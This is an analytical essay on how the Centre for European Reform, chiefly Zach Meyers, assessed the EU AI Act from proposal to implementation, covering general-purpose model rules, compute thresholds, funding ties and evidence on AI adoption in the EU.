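# The Centre for European Reform's analysis of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

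## The AI Act, the Centre for European Reform and what it published

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, including those from foreign companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member-states' governments, spent the next three years amending it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Centre for European Reform (CER), a think-tank with offices in London, Brussels and Berlin, commented on the law from the proposal to the start of its implementation. One researcher, Zach Meyers, wrote nearly all of that commentary, and he wrote the longest paper on AI with his colleague John Springford.

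### The four tiers of the 2021 proposal

The Commission had pointed towards regulation in a 2020 white paper. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, it wanted its proposal of 21 April 2021 to turn Europe into a global hub for trustworthy AI while upholding fundamental rights. The Commission took the proposal's regulatory mechanisms from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer has to show that a toy or a lift meets certain requirements before selling it. How much a company had to show depended mainly on what its AI system was for.

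The top tier was a short list of banned practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, "social scoring" by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The next tier was high-risk systems, which were either safety components of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or systems whose use appeared on a list covering eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit, policing and border control. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, had to manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most uses on the list, it could carry out that assessment itself. The organisation using the system in its own work, which the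 final Act calls the deployer, had lighter duties.

A third group of AI systems had to meet disclosure rules. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and anyone publishing a deepfake had to label it. Everything else, such as spam filters and video games, was classed as minimal-risk and had no new obligations.

*How Europe can make the most of AI* (Meyers and Springford, 2023) put that last boundary in the wrong place. It said that back-end software for optimising supply chains would still have to meet some standards, such as telling customers that they were dealing with AI and logging breaches. Under the Commission's text, such software would normally have been in the bottom tier, which carried no duties. The error is small, but it is relevant to the paper's concern about the cost of low-risk uses.

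### ChatGPT and the dispute over foundation models

Sorting AI systems by purpose works only if each system has a particular purpose. People can use a large language model to draft a sales letter or rank job applicants, and its developer may never learn which. The Council noticed this problem early. Its negotiating position of 6 December 2022, which came six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to a later Commission measure.

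Parliament went further in its June 2023 position, which set separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build their products. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of training data and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Meyers (2024), in *Helping Europe's digital economy take off*, saw this as a change in the character of the law. He wrote that the Commission had aimed at risky uses, and that MEPs then added rules for general-purpose models "regardless of how much risk they pose in practice". His account leaves out the Council's earlier step but fairly describes what Parliament did.

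The three institutions had to agree on the final text in the trilogue, a closed negotiation. In the autumn of 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, was working on a compromise that would place heavier duties on only the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy rejected it in November. In a joint paper, they instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, standard descriptions of what a model can do and how it performed in tests, and would at first face no sanctions for breaking the code. Binding law would apply only to uses of AI. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how AI is used, and they feared for Europe's few model developers. These included France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had both pressed for lighter rules.

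The disagreement was about where in the supply chain a defect can be fixed. If a model gives biased or dangerous answers because of how its developer trained it, a small firm that rents access to it can neither inspect the training data nor retrain the model, so a law that covers only applications puts the duty on the party least able to meet it. If the harm depends mostly on what people do with the model, duties on the developer make many harmless uses more expensive. Both are true of some risks, which made a tiered compromise possible. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a deal without binding rules for the most powerful models, and they secured those rules late on 8 December 2023.

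Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council did so on 21 May. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

### The final rules for general-purpose models

The Act replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and divided these models into two levels. Every provider has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is on the upper level.

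That upper level is for models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is well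 above it.

A provider whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as the size of the training data and the number of business users. It can change the threshold itself by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

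Article 55 then lays four further duties on providers of these models:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

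Until European standards exist, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Compared with this text, Meyers's complaint of February 2024 is about half right. The basic duties do apply whatever the model is for, and the computing power used to make a model is a poor guide to how people use it. But the heavier duties follow a method that Meyers praised in the same brief. He cited the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a good example because it requires the largest platforms to find and reduce systemic risks without prescribing how. Article 55 does much the same for the largest models.

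### The CER and its authors

According to its *Mission statement*, the Centre for European Reform has worked since it was founded in 1998 towards an "open, outward-looking, influential and prosperous European Union". It regards European integration as largely beneficial and looks for areas where the Union underperforms. Its researchers also brief officials, ministers and commissioners in private, so its published papers account for only part of its influence. The organisation does not take a collective position. Its *Integrity statement* encourages staff to reach their own conclusions and forbids them to lobby for particular donors. Its analysis of the AI Act is therefore, in practice, Meyers's own view.

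Meyers was a research fellow when he first wrote about the proposal in 2021, a senior research fellow when he wrote the September 2023 paper, and assistant director by that November. Springford was deputy director when the two wrote together. By the time Meyers appeared in the Centre for European Reform's podcast *The economic future of EU tech regulation* (2025), he had become director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, another think-tank, but remained an associate fellow of the CER.

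### The texts, 2021 to 2024

The earliest comment, dated 13 July 2021, is a short passage in *Reality bytes* (Meyers, 2021), an article on digital co-operation between the EU and the United States. It treated the proposal as a diplomatic problem and did not examine the risk tiers. Washington preferred voluntary standards and existing consumer law, and the chair of the US National Security Commission on AI had accused the EU of failing to be an innovation partner. Meyers expected little bilateral co-operation on AI as a result.

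The Centre published little on the Act in 2022. The titles by Meyers listed for April to July of that year in European Sources Online, a catalogue kept at Cardiff University, concern disinformation, British competition policy, central bank digital currencies and industrial data. In May 2023 he explained in The Guardian's *MEPs to vote on proposed ban on 'Big Brother' AI facial recognition* (2023) why other countries might start from the EU's rules when writing their own. The Centre's substantive analysis begins with a paper he and Springford published on 14 September 2023, arguing for faster adoption of AI and a narrower Act.

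*What does AI mean for Europe?* (Meyers and Zenner, 2023), a podcast of 24 November 2023, was the first of two shorter items released during the dispute over foundation models. It was recorded while the three governments' objections were still holding up the deal. Kai Zenner was head of office and digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat MEP, and so knew the negotiations from Parliament's side. He and Meyers discussed the Act's progress and its chances of becoming a global standard. Zenner also helped compile the think-tank Bruegel's dataset of 116 EU laws relevant to digitalisation, which Meyers used in February 2024.

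Meyers returned to the question of global reach on 8 December 2023, the day of the political agreement, in the Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023). The "Brussels effect" is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how EU standards spread abroad because companies find it easier to follow one rule everywhere. Meyers expected it to last. He pointed out that Europe takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, and that a separate European version of a foundation model would be unattractive because such models improve with more data and user feedback. But he added that firms do split their products when EU rules annoy customers or hold back services they want. He said the AI Act could have this effect and asked the EU to apply it judiciously.

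The brief of 20 February 2024 covered digital policy as a whole. Meyers criticised the general-purpose rules and the overlap between the AI Act and at least four other EU laws, which use terms such as "profiling" and "automated decision-making" without common definitions. He asked the next Commission to tidy up the existing rules before adding new ones. *Better regulation in Europe*, on how the EU makes its laws, followed on 19 March, and an article on competition in AI on 30 May. *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* (Meyers, 2024), published on 25 July, discussed the new British government's plans. The last piece in the series, *Implementing the AI Act* (Meyers, 2024), came out on 6 December and covered how the Commission should put the law into practice.

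### Who paid, and what that shows

A note at the end of the September 2023 paper lists Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the CER's corporate members and adds that the views are solely the authors'. A similar notice in Meyers's May 2022 article, *Can the UK keep up with Europe on digital competition?*, named Amazon, Apple and Facebook. A later CER list, *Corporate members*, places thirteen companies in the higher of two contribution bands, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The CER says its donors are varied enough that no single one can sway its conclusions. That variety protects against one company's displeasure, but it helps less where several members share an interest, as large technology firms do in the rules for AI models.

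The two policy briefs of early 2024 had a separate sponsor, Europe Unlocked. *A Europe Unlocked wish list for Enrico Letta* (2024), from Svenskt Näringsliv (the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise), describes it as a campaign that 17 business organisations launched in November 2023 to press the incoming Commission for more competitiveness through open markets. The press release for the Centre for European Reform's *Better regulation in Europe* acknowledges the coalition's "generous support" and attributes the views to the author alone. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Europe Unlocked Commissioned Reports* (2025) uses a stronger word, listing both briefs among five that the coalition "commissioned" from three think-tanks to shape the debate before the new Commission took office.

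The funding does not settle whether an argument is sound, since a reader can check a claim about Article 51 against the text itself. Disclosure also cannot show what Meyers would have written without the money. His record does not read like that of a spokesman for the companies. In 2021 he called it reasonable to narrow the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, to a handful of firms that would probably all be American. In 2023 he and Springford wrote that big technology companies were keeping too much of the benefit of some technologies for themselves. Other positions suit the members well, especially his opposition to rules that would keep American cloud providers out of parts of the European market.

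The funding is most useful for understanding which questions were chosen. Europe Unlocked paid for work on unlocking the digital economy and on reviving "better regulation", the EU's programme for evidence-based and proportionate laws. None of its five reports is about what Europeans might lose if the EU regulated AI too lightly. Some of the evidence also came from the technology industry. When Meyers warned in February 2024 that the rules for general-purpose models could hurt small firms, he cited a joint statement published by DigitalEurope, the industry's trade association in Brussels.

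## The September 2023 paper: faster adoption and a narrower Act

On 13 September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of the risk of extinction from AI in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Meyers and Springford published *How Europe can make the most of AI* the next day. They worried that European firms would use too little AI and start too late, and the Centre for European Reform titled its press release *Europe's biggest AI challenge is low adoption* (2023).

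### Why adoption came first

Meyers and Springford argued that a new technology raises productivity only once ordinary firms have worked out how to use it, which can take decades. The first personal computer, for example, went on sale in 1971, but computing did not visibly lift American productivity growth until 1995. Europe never had the same jump, because key industries such as finance and retail invested less in computers and software. European companies, they wrote, generally adopt new technology 10 to 15 years after American ones. Services make up about 70 per cent of the EU's output, so another delay in that sector would be expensive.

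For the same reason, the paper argued that Europe did not need to build the leading models itself. At the time, 73 per cent of large AI models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. The paper noted that America grew quickly in the late nineteenth century by using European inventions, while Britain's productivity has stalled despite its strong research because its businesses do not invest in existing technology. AI might spread faster than computers did, since most firms can use it without new infrastructure. The main obstacles to adoption were a shortage of skills and unclear law. Over 70 per cent of EU businesses said a lack of digitally skilled staff was holding back their IT investment, and many could not tell who would be liable if a model defamed someone. The paper recommended tax incentives, research grants, training, work visas and legal changes.

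They also thought binding rules would be useful. Large AI developers had publicly promised to behave responsibly, but customers trust such promises only as far as they trust the company making them, so voluntary pledges help a famous company more than a start-up. Binding rules give customers a reason to trust both. The authors accepted that some small firms would struggle to comply, but still expected the rules to help them compete on more equal terms in the long run. This position was somewhat unexpected from a think-tank with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its corporate members. It also differs from the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy proposed two months later.

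The weakest argument in the September 2023 paper is about timing. According to the paper, firms learn by doing, and only after AI is widely adopted can anyone see whether it poses risks that need more regulation. Waiting is reasonable for harms that appear early and are easy to undo, such as a badly drafted letter, but less so for a biased model that ends up in hundreds of recruitment tools before anyone measures the bias.

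### What the adoption figures show

The paper's most prominent figure, that 8 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in 2021, was two years old, but the share had hardly changed since. It was 7.7 per cent in 2021 and 8.1 per cent in 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The share then rose to 13.5 per cent in 2024, as the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reported, and to 20 per cent in 2025, which is still the latest EU-wide figure and is repeated in Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

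Some national statistics offices have already published results for 2026. In Germany, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 26 to 37 per cent in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it rose by 17 points to 55 per cent, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The next EU figure will probably be well above 20 per cent.

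The share of firms using AI varies widely by country and sector. In 2025 it was 42 per cent in Denmark and 5.2 per cent in Romania. It was above 60 per cent in information and communication but generally below 12 per cent in construction, transport and hospitality. A firm counts as a user if it has even one AI technology, so a shop with a single chatbot subscription counts the same as a bank that has automated its back office.

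It is harder to establish whether adoption raises productivity. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the business federation Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) found that higher AI use was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. This supports the CER's main hope in the September 2023 paper but does not prove that AI caused the higher productivity, because productive businesses may buy AI sooner.

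Adoption more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the EU was finishing the AI Act and starting to apply it. The duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, and nobody knows how fast adoption would have grown without the Act. Still, the rise makes it unlikely that fear of the law was holding most firms back. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025) made the narrower claim that technology companies seemed to have occasionally delayed AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act.

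### Competition between model developers

Firms can only adopt AI widely if they can get good models at a fair price, so Meyers and Springford spent about a quarter of the paper on whether the market would stay open to competition. They listed about thirty models or groups of models from a dozen or so countries, many of them at least partly open. Much training data was public, researchers kept leaving large companies for start-ups, and the cost of training was falling by roughly 60 per cent a year. The biggest barrier might be the shortage of graphics processing units, the chips used for training. They concluded that it was too early to judge and that competition authorities should watch closely and be ready to act.

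The paper's example of a language model that Stanford researchers built for $600 is weaker evidence than it seems, because they started from LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train. The $600 covered only the adaptation, and building a model from scratch was expensive.

The large companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that small AI firms raised in 2023, and by the following spring Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two thirds of the cloud computing market. In *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI*, Meyers (2024) accepted that such companies would matter and wanted them to compete with each other. Nvidia, Meta and Apple had no large cloud businesses, so they had good reason to stop the three cloud companies from controlling AI. Nvidia was selling AI services directly to users, Meta was releasing fairly open models that ran on many clouds, and Apple was reportedly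 designing AI that ran on the user's own device.

Meyers feared that large technology companies would avoid competing with each other. For example, Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on iPhones, which has probably weakened Apple's interest in building a rival. He wanted regulators to make it easy to switch between cloud providers and between AI models, and to prevent cloud companies from cutting off start-ups that became too disruptive.

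In October 2024, Fortune reported that the start-up Character.AI had stopped building its own large language models because doing so had become "insanely expensive". OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at about the same time. Competition between a few very large companies may be enough to keep prices down for European firms that want to rent a model, but it does little to help European start-ups that want to build one.

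### Existing law and sandboxes

The paper's first objection was that the draft Act did not explain how data protection, copyright, discrimination and liability law, which companies using AI also have to follow, applied to them. For example, it was unclear whether a developer that had unlawfully trained a model on personal data had to retrain it. Meyers and Springford wanted a review of EU and national law together, followed by guidance, which they thought would often make new legislation unnecessary.

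They were right about the 2021 text, and the final Act filled only part of the gap. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy but leaves data protection law as it was. The European Data Protection Board, the body of national data protection authorities, answered the retraining question in an opinion of December 2024. Under that opinion, an authority may, depending on the case, order the deletion of unlawfully used data or even of the model. Liability remains less settled. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and dropped it in 2025. Meyers regretted this because the directive could have clarified what firms along the supply chain were responsible for, though it might also have added complexity.

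The paper also called for better regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a system under a regulator's supervision before launching it. It objected that the proposed sandboxes would help firms comply with only two laws, the AI Act and data protection law. The proposal was somewhat broader, since Article 53 also mentioned other EU and national laws supervised within the sandbox. But a participant that followed the regulator's advice could still be fined later.

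Under the final Act, a firm in a sandbox cannot be fined under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the guidance in good faith. It also cannot be fined under other laws if the authorities responsible for them took part. The Act also requires every member-state to have at least one sandbox, originally by August 2026.

### The definition of AI and the cost of low-risk uses

The 2021 proposal defined AI as software that used a technique listed in an annex to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The annex included statistical methods as well as machine learning, so a credit-scoring formula from the 1990s could have counted as AI. Meyers and Springford worried that the law would cover established technology, such as the algorithms behind Google's search engine.

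Under the final definition, a system must have some autonomy and infer from its input how to generate an output. An accompanying recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude very simple predictions, such as a forecast based on a past average. These limits answer part of the objection, but Google's search engine still falls within the definition because it uses machine learning.

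Being covered by the definition creates little work in itself, because most duties depend on the risk tier. The paper overlooked this when it warned that "almost all uses of AI would involve some additional compliance costs", even for systems that had been in place for years. Under the Commission's proposal, most uses carried no duties, and high-risk systems already on the market would have had to comply only if their design or purpose changed significantly. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and wanted stricter rules, also wrote in *Byte by byte* that most AI would face very little regulation, if any, under the proposal.

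The warning fits Parliament's version better. MEPs wanted everyone covered by the law to try to follow a set of general principles and to ensure that staff understood AI. The staff requirement stayed in the Act adopted in 2024. A firm also has to work out which tier its system is in. The costs of these requirements should be small for most firms.

In 2025 Meyers described the burden very differently, writing that most AI applications would face "very few substantive obligations", mostly about transparency, and that only high-risk uses would face requirements heavy enough to keep small firms out. For ordinary business uses the final Act is close to the 2021 proposal, so his new description is mainly a better reading of the same structure. He still found the risk categories crude, since all AI used to evaluate learning outcomes counts as high-risk. However, Article 6 exempts some tools on the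 high-risk list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, as long as they do not profile people.

### Who carries the duties

Meyers and Springford wrote that the Commission's proposal placed most responsibility on the deployer of an AI system rather than its developer. In the Act's own terms, this is incorrect, because most duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider. The organisation using the system, which the proposal called the "user", mainly had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked negotiators to replace "user" with "deployer", and the final Act uses "deployer".

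The paper seems to use "deployer" in a broader sense. Its diagram of the supply chain divides businesses into developers of foundation models and deployers, and appears to count firms that adapt or retrain a model as deployers. Many such firms are providers under the Act. On this reading, the sentence makes a fair point, because the proposal put the duties on whoever turned a model into a product with a particular purpose, and that firm might have no access to the model's code or training data.

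A hypothetical software firm in Ghent sells a tool that drafts supply contracts. It rents a closed model from an American developer and adapts it with its own templates, without seeing the code or training data. Contract drafting was not on the 2021 list of high-risk uses, so the American developer would have had no duties and the Ghent firm almost none, apart from telling people they were dealing with AI if the tool had a chat function.

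Under the final Act, the firm must also ensure that its staff understand AI. It must ensure that the tool marks its text as machine-generated in a form that software can detect, unless the tool only helps with standard editing. The developer must inform the firm about what the model can and cannot do.

Suppose the firm instead downloads an open-source model and trains it further on old contracts. Its position under the proposal would have been the same, and its duties for the drafting tool under the final Act are also the same. But the model's developer may not have to provide that information, because the Act exempts open-source models below the systemic-risk level. The firm can examine the model itself, though many developers who publish a model keep the training data private.

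The extra training is very unlikely to make the Ghent firm a model provider. Commission guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the model has 70 billion parameters and the contracts contain 100 million tokens, the extra training takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Training the original on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 150,000 times as many.

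If the firm sold a version for ranking job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to show that the system was accurate and properly tested. It would depend heavily on what the American developer disclosed if it used the closed model, and would have to do more of the testing itself if it used the open one. The authors' concern about the supply chain is strongest in cases like this, but they expected many of the largest productivity gains to come from activities such as document drafting and record-keeping, where the problem hardly arises.

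By 2025 Meyers had another doubt about the supply chain. The final Act relies on developers to vouch for their models and pass the necessary information to the firms that build on them. But many developers train their models on the outputs of other models, so they may not be able to give the assurances the law requires. He suggested that regulators accept genuine best efforts. It is hardest to give assurances about where training data came from. A developer can still test how the finished model behaves, whatever it was trained on.

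### The case for duties on model developers

The paper's remaining objection was to a high "baseline" of regulation for every foundation model, even one with only low-risk uses. It cited an open letter in which more than 150 European chief executives made the same argument. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founding adviser of Mistral AI, which would have been subject to the rules.

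The final baseline is fairly low, since it requires no safety testing below the systemic-risk level. In February 2024 Meyers warned that the general-purpose rules could hurt small AI firms, but in May he wrote that the Act's architects had avoided excessive regulation that would disproportionately burden them.

The strongest arguments for regulating developers came from two non-profit organisations. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, written against the three governments' proposal, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that companies such as OpenAI already sell access to their models as products, and that a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. It also argued that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens. The institute distrusted voluntary codes because the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving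 the EU's code on disinformation. It noted that the European Digital SME Alliance, on behalf of 45,000 enterprises, had also objected to burdening application developers disproportionately, so small firms had reasons to want rules for the companies whose models they use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute went further, calling for developers to notify regulators when they began large training runs and to pass an independent assessment before releasing a foundation model widely. It compared these models to the riskiest class of medical devices and opposed exempting open-source models. Meyers and Springford had argued that duties on open-source developers would not stop a business from later changing a model in harmful ways. That is true, but a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, so testing before release is the developer's best chance to catch faults. Small developers would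 find outside assessments hardest to afford, which is a good argument for requiring them only for the most capable models.

The paper did not resolve this conflict. It opposed both heavy duties for firms that cannot see inside a model and a high baseline for the companies that built it. It recognised that one rule would not suit every business model, but did not say who should be responsible for a fault in each case.

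### Extinction risk and "autocomplete"

How much to ask of developers depends partly on how much harm their models could do, and Meyers and Springford spent two sentences on the risk of extinction. They wrote that von der Leyen had "talked up" this risk, and that such alarmism was unwarranted for a technology that was useful but "currently no more than an advanced form of autocomplete". She had been quoting a statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in May 2023. The paper, which was about economics, gave no further argument for dismissing the risk.

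Language models do generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but that does not show what they can or cannot achieve. That description also did not fit all of the AI in the paper, whose list of models included AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The warning was largely about future systems, so a description of current ones could not answer it.

By late 2026 the description was badly out of date. Models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved well-known open problems in mathematics. Such skills can also do damage, since an agent that can repair a program can look for flaws to attack.

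It is now much harder to use how language models produce text as a reason to dismiss the possibility of severe harm, though none of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. Unlike its case for faster adoption, the paper's case for light duties on model developers partly depends on dismissing that possibility, because testing a model before release is more useful when the model could do serious damage.

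## The March and July 2024 papers: self-regulation, Commission discretion and the British alternative

In March 2024 Meyers turned from the content of the AI Act to how the EU makes its laws. The Centre for European Reform's *Better regulation in Europe* mentions AI in only two short passages, but much of its criticism applies to the Act. In July he advised Britain's new Labour government, which had promised its own AI law. By then he had changed his mind about whether voluntary commitments were enough.

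### What the investment survey measured

Meyers opened the March paper by claiming that firms in Europe were "far more likely" than American ones to name regulation as a major obstacle. In December 2024 he wrote that American firms were more likely than European ones to report business regulations as a barrier to investment, which cast doubt on the common view that Europe overregulates. Both times he cited the European Investment Bank's survey for 2023.

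*EIB Investment Survey 2023* (Delanote and Zeppi, 2023) reported answers from 12,030 firms in the EU and 802 in the United States. Business regulations were a major or minor obstacle to investment for 61 per cent of EU firms and 71 per cent of American ones. In answer to a separate question, mostly about trade disruptions such as shortages of raw materials, 17 per cent of EU firms and 11 per cent of American ones said that compliance with new regulations, standards or certifications had been a major obstacle to their business since the start of 2022. Both gaps are probably too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error for the American figures is about 6 points for percentages near 70 and 4 points for those near 10.

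Each of Meyers's claims has some support. The March paper does not identify the question behind its claim, but the wording fits the question about disruptions. A gap of six points hardly justifies "far more likely". The December claim is better supported because it uses the direct question about investment.

Neither result is strong evidence about EU law. The interviews took place before the AI Act existed, and "business regulations" includes national rules. In Denmark, 29 per cent of firms called business regulations an obstacle to investment, compared with 83 per cent in Portugal, although both countries apply the same EU regulations.

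### Amendments without impact assessments

The Commission usually publishes an impact assessment, a study of expected costs and benefits, with a major proposal. Since 2003, Parliament and the Council have also promised to assess their own substantial amendments. According to the March paper, the Council had never done so. It hired consultants to do this work from 2018 to 2022 but never used them. Only one parliamentary committee asked for an assessment in 2022.

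Meyers thought the trilogue made this worse, because negotiators change their positions in private and the final text appears only weeks or months after the deal. His example was the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected devices. The Commission wanted firms to report actively exploited weaknesses to the EU's cybersecurity agency, while governments wanted them reported to national authorities. The compromise often required both, which Meyers considered worse for security than either proposal.

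The AI Act would have been an equally good example of a proposal that changed substantially without a revised impact assessment. The Commission's 2021 assessment predated the separate rules for general-purpose models, and the negotiators settled the computing threshold in the trilogue without a new assessment. They had reasons to hurry, since ChatGPT had made the proposal outdated and European elections were due in June 2024. But even a short study could have estimated how many models would cross the threshold, and how soon. Meyers suggested that the Commission use its right to issue a revised assessment more often when the other institutions make substantial changes.

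### The Commission's power over the high-risk list

The March paper also criticised delegated acts, which get less scrutiny than ordinary laws. In the year to May 2023, only three of 598 delegated acts and implementing measures came with an impact assessment. Meyers objected that delegated acts would let the Commission add new uses to the AI Act's high-risk list. A firm could develop a product outside the list and later face costs high enough to drive it from the market. He wrote that the Commission only had to consider certain factors, not meet any "hard rules".

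That was wrong even about the 2021 proposal, which Meyers was describing. Under Article 7, the Commission could add a new use to the list only if it belonged to one of the eight areas already there and posed at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The final Act keeps both conditions. The factors Meyers mentioned only help the Commission judge the risk.

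The Commission therefore cannot add ordinary supply-chain software, which belongs to none of the eight areas. It could perhaps add the pricing of home insurance, because the list already covers life and health insurance under essential services. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, or six if they asked for more time.

The final Act also requires the Commission to weigh a system's benefits, a factor absent from the proposal, and allows it to remove uses from the list. Some uncertainty remains because whether two risks are equivalent is a matter of judgement, and because the Commission can also change the exemptions under Article 6 for tools that do only minor tasks. It must delete an exemption if there is concrete and reliable evidence that people would otherwise lose protection. A product that relies on that exemption could therefore become high-risk even though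 the list had not changed.

In December 2024 Meyers extended the complaint to the rules for general-purpose models. It is stronger there, because Article 51 requires the Commission to change the computing threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, without conditions like the two in Article 7. Meyers asked the Commission to publish guidelines quickly on whether and how it meant to develop the law's scope. Guidelines would take little effort and help firms plan, but they would not bind a later Commission that saw new risks.

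### From voluntary commitments to binding rules

Meyers wanted the EU to try self-regulation and co-regulation before writing detailed rules, so that firms would decide how to meet a policy goal, either alone or with regulators. His model for AI in March was Britain. The Conservative government had told companies that it expected safe and responsible AI, was working to explain how existing law applied and reportedly planned to publish criteria for when it would legislate. Meyers thought this approach "seems likely to encourage innovation". The EU had meanwhile pressed ahead with a law that it had to rework substantially as the technology changed. He gave no figures on investment or new products to support the comparison.

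Four months later, Meyers wrote that voluntary standards "have proven insufficient", because several providers of large models had not complied with the British arrangement. He now wanted binding rules for the most powerful models, and called the EU's main requirements for them "broadly sensible".

New evidence probably explains much of the change. Meyers linked to an April 2024 Politico article reporting that most leading developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that the government had expected. In March he had praised the government for being ready to step in if companies failed, so a call for binding rules was consistent with his earlier position.

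The March passage covered AI in general, but in July Meyers wanted binding rules for only a few developers. Labour had just won an election after promising such rules, so the practical question was how to write them. The July article does not name Europe Unlocked, the business coalition that paid for the March paper, as a sponsor. There is no evidence that this affected his conclusions.

The March paper is the exception in his work. In September 2023, he and Springford had argued that customers trust binding rules more than company pledges. The July article does not mention that he had recently recommended the arrangement it calls insufficient.

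### Rules for models, existing law for uses

Labour's manifesto promised rules for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Meyers supported this but advised against copying the EU's rules for every firm that designs or uses AI systems. He thought existing law on cybersecurity, employment and equality could deal with misuse. Britain had about 3,000 AI firms with revenues of £10 billion a year. Lighter rules on how AI is used might make it a more attractive place to try new products.

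He based this division partly on international agreement. The G7, the UK's AI Safety Summit and President Biden's executive order on AI had all supported transparency and safety for powerful models, but there was much less agreement on which uses were most dangerous.

He also relied on the Brussels effect. As in December 2023, he expected developers to follow the EU's rules worldwide because they want their models used everywhere. Similar British rules would then do little extra harm, though he admitted they might also be unnecessary. Firms can more easily vary how they use AI between countries, and he gave the example of Apple, which had delayed some AI features in the EU.

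Apple's case is weak evidence about the AI Act, because the company blamed the Digital Markets Act instead. Apple said that law's requirement to work with other companies' products could put users' privacy and security at risk. It brought the features to European iPhones in spring 2025. Still, the case shows that a large company will hold back a product from Europe, at least for a while.

Model developers can also withhold their models from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Meyers had expected the Brussels effect to be strongest for models, but a developer that can refuse to license a model in Europe can avoid both following EU rules everywhere and building a separate European version.

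The international agreement he relied on has also weakened. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Mok argued in a 2025 essay, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for earlier digital services. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want models trained on their own languages and cultures. Mok still thought the size of the EU's market gave it influence.

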